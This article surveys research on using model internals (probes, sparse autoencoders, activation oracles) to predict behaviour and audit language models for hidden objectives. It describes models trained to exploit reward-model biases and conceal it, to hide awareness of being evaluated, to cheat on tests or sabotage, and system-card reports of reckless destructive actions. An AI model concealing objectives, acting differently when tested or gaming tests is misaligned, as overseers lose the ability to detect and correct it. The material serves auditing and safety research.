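A probe can predict whether a model's answer will be correct, rather than the answer itself. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt and compared them with two methods that use only the text. One uses the length of the question, and the other, TF-IDF, counts the words in the question and gives more weight to rarer ones. The table shows the average AUC on three sets of maths problems.

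| Model | Activations | Word counts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, high effort | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The Qwen results are for single answers, and the GPT-OSS results are for the most common of five answers. The activations added between 0.05 and 0.20 to the AUC from word counts. For the general-purpose Qwen model, however, question length alone was a better predictor than the activations.

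As GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This fits the results on hard questions, since more of the work that determines success happens after the probe predicts. A small neural network used as the probe reached an AUC of 0.76 at high effort, so the model may hold some of the missing information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

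These predictions were still useful for deciding which model should receive each question. On one set of maths problems, choosing models this way matched the best model's accuracy at up to 70% lower cost.

Activations add even less when the text already contains everything the probe is looking for. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a language model agent must track which files are locked as it reads a history of commands. Probes on its activations averaged 79% accuracy, with locked and unlocked files weighted equally, compared with 77% for word counts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A short program that replayed the commands was right every time.

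He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, tried to predict whether a model would change its answer in the next turn. They gave Gemma 3 4B maths questions and repeatedly replied "Think again" or "You are wrong". They used equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so guessing would score 0.5.

With "Think again", the probe's score rose to 0.89 by layer 3 and stayed there. With "You are wrong", it never rose above 0.58. He and colleagues call this score an accuracy in one place and a predicted probability in another. They give no error bars and have no text-only baseline. A signal that appears as early as layer 3 could come from something simple, such as how many times the user has asked.

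Black-box data can predict how often a model will be right after many turns. He and colleagues counted how often each model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and from wrong to right. If 10% of right answers become wrong at each turn and 5% of wrong answers become right, accuracy settles at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or 33%. On maths questions with the prompt "Think again", the method's prediction for turn ten was within four percentage points of the actual accuracy for both models tested. A probe would add information about which answers will change, which this method doesn't show.

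### Probes for unspoken evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and it doesn't always mention the test in its output. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, but mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3%. For the earlier Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.5% and 11.0%. A probe could help detect recognition that the model doesn't mention, but researchers normally have no way to check whether the probe is right.

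Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to provide the missing check. The model learned to put § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation, and not to discuss this in its reasoning. When the prompt said it wasn't an evaluation, § appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, so the symbol does seem to track what the model treats as a test.

They then tried to predict the symbol with methods built on the model as it was before this training. These included ten probes, the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words the model is likely to write, and an Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives each method's AUC just before the reasoning began. They built the "contrast probe" from pairs of prompts that told the model whether it was talking to a user or an evaluator.

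| Prompts | Best probe | Contrast probe | Best Jacobian Lens score | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method worked on all four sets. The best probe did well on two sets but no better than guessing on the other two, and the four probes built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of ten probes and the best of 22 Jacobian Lens scores after seeing the results.

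The high scores on BBH are weak evidence about evaluation awareness, because a probe could have scored highly by detecting only the first word of the prompt. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, higher than any method in the table.

A successful steering experiment also does not guarantee that a probe built from the same direction will predict behaviour well. Adding the contrast probe's direction to the activations raised the share of answers with the symbol from 5% to 41% on a set of harmful requests, although the probe's median AUC was below 0.5.

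The later training may have made this test harder by changing how the model represents evaluations. Probes trained to predict the symbol itself would probably do better, but ordinary models don't print such a symbol, so nobody could train probes for them that way.

### Beliefs that a model doesn't act on

Activations can contain information that a model fails to use. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on sequences of brackets, a task that requires keeping track of how many are still open. A probe read this number correctly from the model's activations 82% of the time, but the model got none of the final answers right. Someone who assumed that the model used the number, and so predicted correct answers, would have been wrong every time.

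*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found a similar gap in games. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent who picked each action with a fixed probability. Just before each move, a probe estimated these probabilities from the model's activations. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked.

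Suppose the probe shows that the model expects its opponent to play A 70% of the time. If matching the opponent on A earns 4 points, matching on B earns 5 and anything else earns none, the expected score is 2.8 for A and 1.5 for B, so a model that acted on this belief would play A.

The models often didn't choose the better action. Playing the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, this strategy would have captured 96.2% of the possible improvement. Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play. If every mistake lowered the payoff by the same amount, Llama chose the better action about 67% of the time. A predictor who assumed that Llama always acts on its decoded beliefs would then be wrong in roughly a third of cases.

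In this game, the opponent's probability of choosing each action is close to how often that action has appeared so far, and a probe given only the information in the prompt did nearly as well as one given activations. Activations added more for finding the game's equilibrium and identifying which type of opponent the model faced, where probes limited to the prompt stayed near chance.

Steering confirmed that the link from beliefs to actions is weak. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In a version of poker, gpt-oss stayed at about 50%. This is partly because the models favoured one action letter over the other regardless of the payoffs.

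Good play didn't depend on a readable belief either. In the version where the opponent's type was hardest to decode, the larger models chose the best action most often, perhaps because they responded directly to the opponent's past moves. To predict a model's actions, it is therefore better to train a probe on the actions themselves, as the tool-call studies did, than to decode the model's beliefs and assume it acts on them.

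## Finding a hidden objective with and without access to internals

Training a probe requires examples of the behaviour it should detect. An auditor who suspects a model has a hidden objective, but doesn't know what it is, has no such examples. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one group trains a model towards a secret objective and others try to discover it. The first group knows the objective, so it can check the auditors' findings and compare auditors who have access to the model's internals with auditors who don't.

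### Anthropic's 2025 game

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. Their model secretly tried to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training, which had three stages:

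1. The model trained on synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes.
2. It learned to exploit all but a few of these biases in its answers.
3. It learned to conceal that it was doing so.

Sheshadri and Gupta's replica also exploited the biases held out of the second training stage, which it had encountered only in written descriptions. An auditor who discovers such an objective can therefore predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

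Four teams investigated the original model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking the model in conversation, and using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break activations into features that people can often label, such as "chemistry" or "movie recommendations".

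The result suggests that inspection works, but the winning teams had both the weights and the training data. Someone who can search the training data can find the documents about reward models without any interpretability tool. To separate the effects of the two, the organisers would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data. The SAE had also been trained on the synthetic documents, which an auditor with only the weights wouldn't have had.

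Conversation could also yield clues. The model had learned not to reveal its objective when speaking as the assistant, so Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead. About 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a third-person text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the continuations did. At those rates, 100 user messages or 20 continuations would probably include at least one clue, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

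Both tricks failed on the replica, which was based on Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues found an SAE feature that became active wherever the replica exploited a bias, even though this SAE had never seen the synthetic documents. But they already knew the hidden objective, and they found the feature with prompts from the model's own training data. In the original Llama, the feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor would have learned little from its usual meaning. They say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a real auditing team.

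### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start each attempt without that knowledge. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

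Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated its success rate.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer tool that translates activations into prose. One language model describes an activation in words, another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction more accurate. According to the technology site Noqta, auditing agents with this tool identified hidden motivations in 12% to 15% of attempts on an automated benchmark, compared with under 3% for the baselines. That is a large relative gain from access to internals, but the agents still failed in most attempts.

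### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing one model with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, some argue against AI regulation and some are secretly loyal to a country. Half learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it, and all were then trained not to confess to it.

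The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives success rates over all 56 models, with 16 runs per model for each tool.

| Extra tool | Uses internals? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
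| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (choosing the first words of the model's answer), with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

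In the first three rows, a second language model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the tool. Most of the gain came from these prompts, since the same tools were useless when the agent wrote its own. These are black-box methods, but they require control over the prompt format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer.

The five tools that used internals helped only on some models. When the training against confessing was weaker, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations. When that training was stronger, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

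Inspection looks better in some individual cases. In one set of 16 runs, the agent discovered the model's opposition to AI regulation once by chatting, eight times with an SAE, whose active features concerned AI governance, and 14 times with an Activation Oracle. But it succeeded 15 times with the prefilling tool and 15 times with the text-completion tool, neither of which uses internals.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without the agent reaching the right answer. One model cheated at programming by writing code that passed only the known test cases. The SAE showed features about the input format of programming competitions, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles. Honesty steering, on the other hand, made models admit to misconduct they hadn't been trained to commit, and the agent followed these false leads.

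Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence. The scoring is also lenient, because an agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, while a real auditor has to know which of ten suspicions to act on.

A smaller test of Anthropic's own audits did count false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Flipping a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. But the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide what they were doing, so the task was easier than the 2025 game.

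### Predicting decisions from ten examples

An auditor who can name a hidden behaviour may still be unable to predict particular choices. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured prediction directly in *Pando*. They trained 720 versions of a small Gemma 2 model to follow a secret rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each case lists ten facts, and the rule uses one to four of them. For example, a model might say yes only if logging is off and oversight is low.

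GPT-5.1 received ten cases with the model's decisions and proposed a rule, which GPT-4.1 then used to predict the decisions in 90 new cases. In some conditions, GPT-5.1 also received one interpretability tool's output on the same ten cases. A third of the models had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third to give false explanations and a third to give none. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

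| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Someone who always guessed a model's more common answer would be right at most about 60% of the time. When the model explains itself truthfully, asking it works best. Otherwise the best method is relevance patching, a refinement of gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" would change if one part of the input changed slightly. If the preference shifts with the oversight level but not with the car's colour, the rule probably uses the oversight level.

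The other tools mostly detected which facts were in the prompt, and GPT-5.1 could already read the prompt. The logit lens, for instance, translates activations from the middle of the network into words. Zhong and colleagues tested how well the tools' scores separated facts in the rule from facts outside it. Both gradient methods had an AUC above 0.79, while SAE features did no better than guessing.

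Part of the advantage of gradients could come from better statistics rather than access to internals. A simple program that was given the form of the rules and took a vote among those consistent with the ten decisions scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. Relevance patching beat it by about three points in the first two and by almost nothing in the third. Internals helped more when there were fewer examples. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led the predictor with no extra information by about ten points, except where models explained themselves truthfully.

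Anyone who can calculate a model's gradients can also run it on the 90 new cases and see its answers, so gradients are useful mainly for describing the rule.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, moved from planted rules to odd behaviors that arise on their own. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the range is actually 2 to 11. After an investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 answers, so the misleading names were the cause.

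The researchers collected more than a thousand such edits for each model. Half changed the behaviour a lot, and half hardly changed it. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and predicted whether each edit would matter. It could also use an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE.

None of the tools helped. On Gemma, they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across tools and settings. The result was the same with a second target model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings without improving the result. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, such as the parameter names and the stated range, but for edits that mattered, the autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link between them in only 0.6% of cases.

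Training on the results of earlier experiments worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour, and they became about as accurate as Opus 4.8. Their accuracy doesn't seem to depend on special access to themselves, because a Llama model trained on the same records about Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of edits on it just as well.

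Simpler tools have also done better in other comparisons. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on SAE features, and it gave SAE research a lower priority. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar finding by Chalnev about a tool that turns activations into text. The tool's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations more accurately, so a description can identify an activation without containing any useful information about it.

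More training doesn't reliably fix this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such tools could reveal knowledge a model hadn't stated, a hint that had misled it, or a fact it had made up. Scores on every test rose early in training, but some later fell. Letting the tool read several layers and positions at once helped.

### Whether planted objectives are easier to find

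Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do well on planted secrets and badly on natural behaviour because training a model narrowly on one secret leaves a concept active where nothing in the conversation explains it. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An auditor can look for a concept that is active as the model starts its reply but absent from the prompt, which is probably the secret word. The cause of the randomNum mistake was in the prompt, so there was no unexplained concept for an auditor to find.

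In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk showed up about equally often. They then used an Activation Oracle to compare each model's activations with those of the model it came from, on prompts unrelated to the quirk.

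| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success in identifying it |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Those with the quirk mixed into their original preference training | 10.8% |
| Models trained on the outputs of a directly trained model | 16.3% |

The second row is probably closest to how an unwanted objective would arise by accident, and it has the lowest figure. Even that test was easier than a real audit, because an auditor of a new frontier model often has no version without the objective to compare it with. Inspection worked better than reading the models' outputs on unrelated prompts, which revealed almost nothing, but the reader in that test couldn't ask its own questions. Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of the main comparison because they gave so little valid signal.

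More realistic models aren't always harder to interpret, though. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that crude training can damage a model's general abilities. When they retrained 80 of the Pando models more gently, the logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. Some of Pando's negative results may therefore be due to damaged models as well as weak tools. In their own suite of 163 medical models with planted biases, interpretability tools helped an auditor find a racial bias, but honesty steering made an age bias harder to find.

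Researchers usually defend planted objectives on the grounds that only these have a known answer. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether the audit failed or there was nothing to find. Anthropic makes this argument for its auditing agents but concedes that planted behaviours may not resemble real ones. However, the randomNum experiment shows that natural behaviour can also have a known answer if somebody can edit the prompt and measure the effect. This method doesn't work for an objective that shows itself only in situations the auditor can't create, so planted models are still necessary for the cases people worry about most. Success rates on planted models are best read as optimistic estimates for tools that detect traces of recent training.

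### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is the report a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards now routinely include evidence from model internals, and the card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on it. *Section 4b*, an online summary of that card, reports that an automated system sampled conversations during training and looked for SAE features linked to deception, distress, cheating on rewards and awareness of being tested. The summary also covers the model's ability to keep secrets.

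In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Internal evidence indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive as it took them. The researchers were interpreting actions they had already seen, not predicting new ones.

Evidence about test awareness comes closer to a prediction. Noqta reports that during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders found unspoken awareness of being tested in about 16% of destructive coding tasks and 26% of coding benchmark prompts, but in under 1% of real conversations. The signal was more common in actual tests, as it should be. But it might partly be a response to coding, so a fairer comparison would use real coding requests.

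A summary by the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) puts Mythos 5's rate of hidden awareness of being graded at about 24% in training tasks with a high risk of cheating. According to the summary, this awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself. If that is right, someone who took the awareness as a warning of bad code would have been wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards mostly report using these tools on questions where no other method can check the answer, and that the cards' claims are cautious for that reason. One partial check is to change the internal signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic did this by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, it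 should behave worse once the signal is gone. The experiment also needs a comparison with equally strong changes in random directions, as in the steering experiments on small models.
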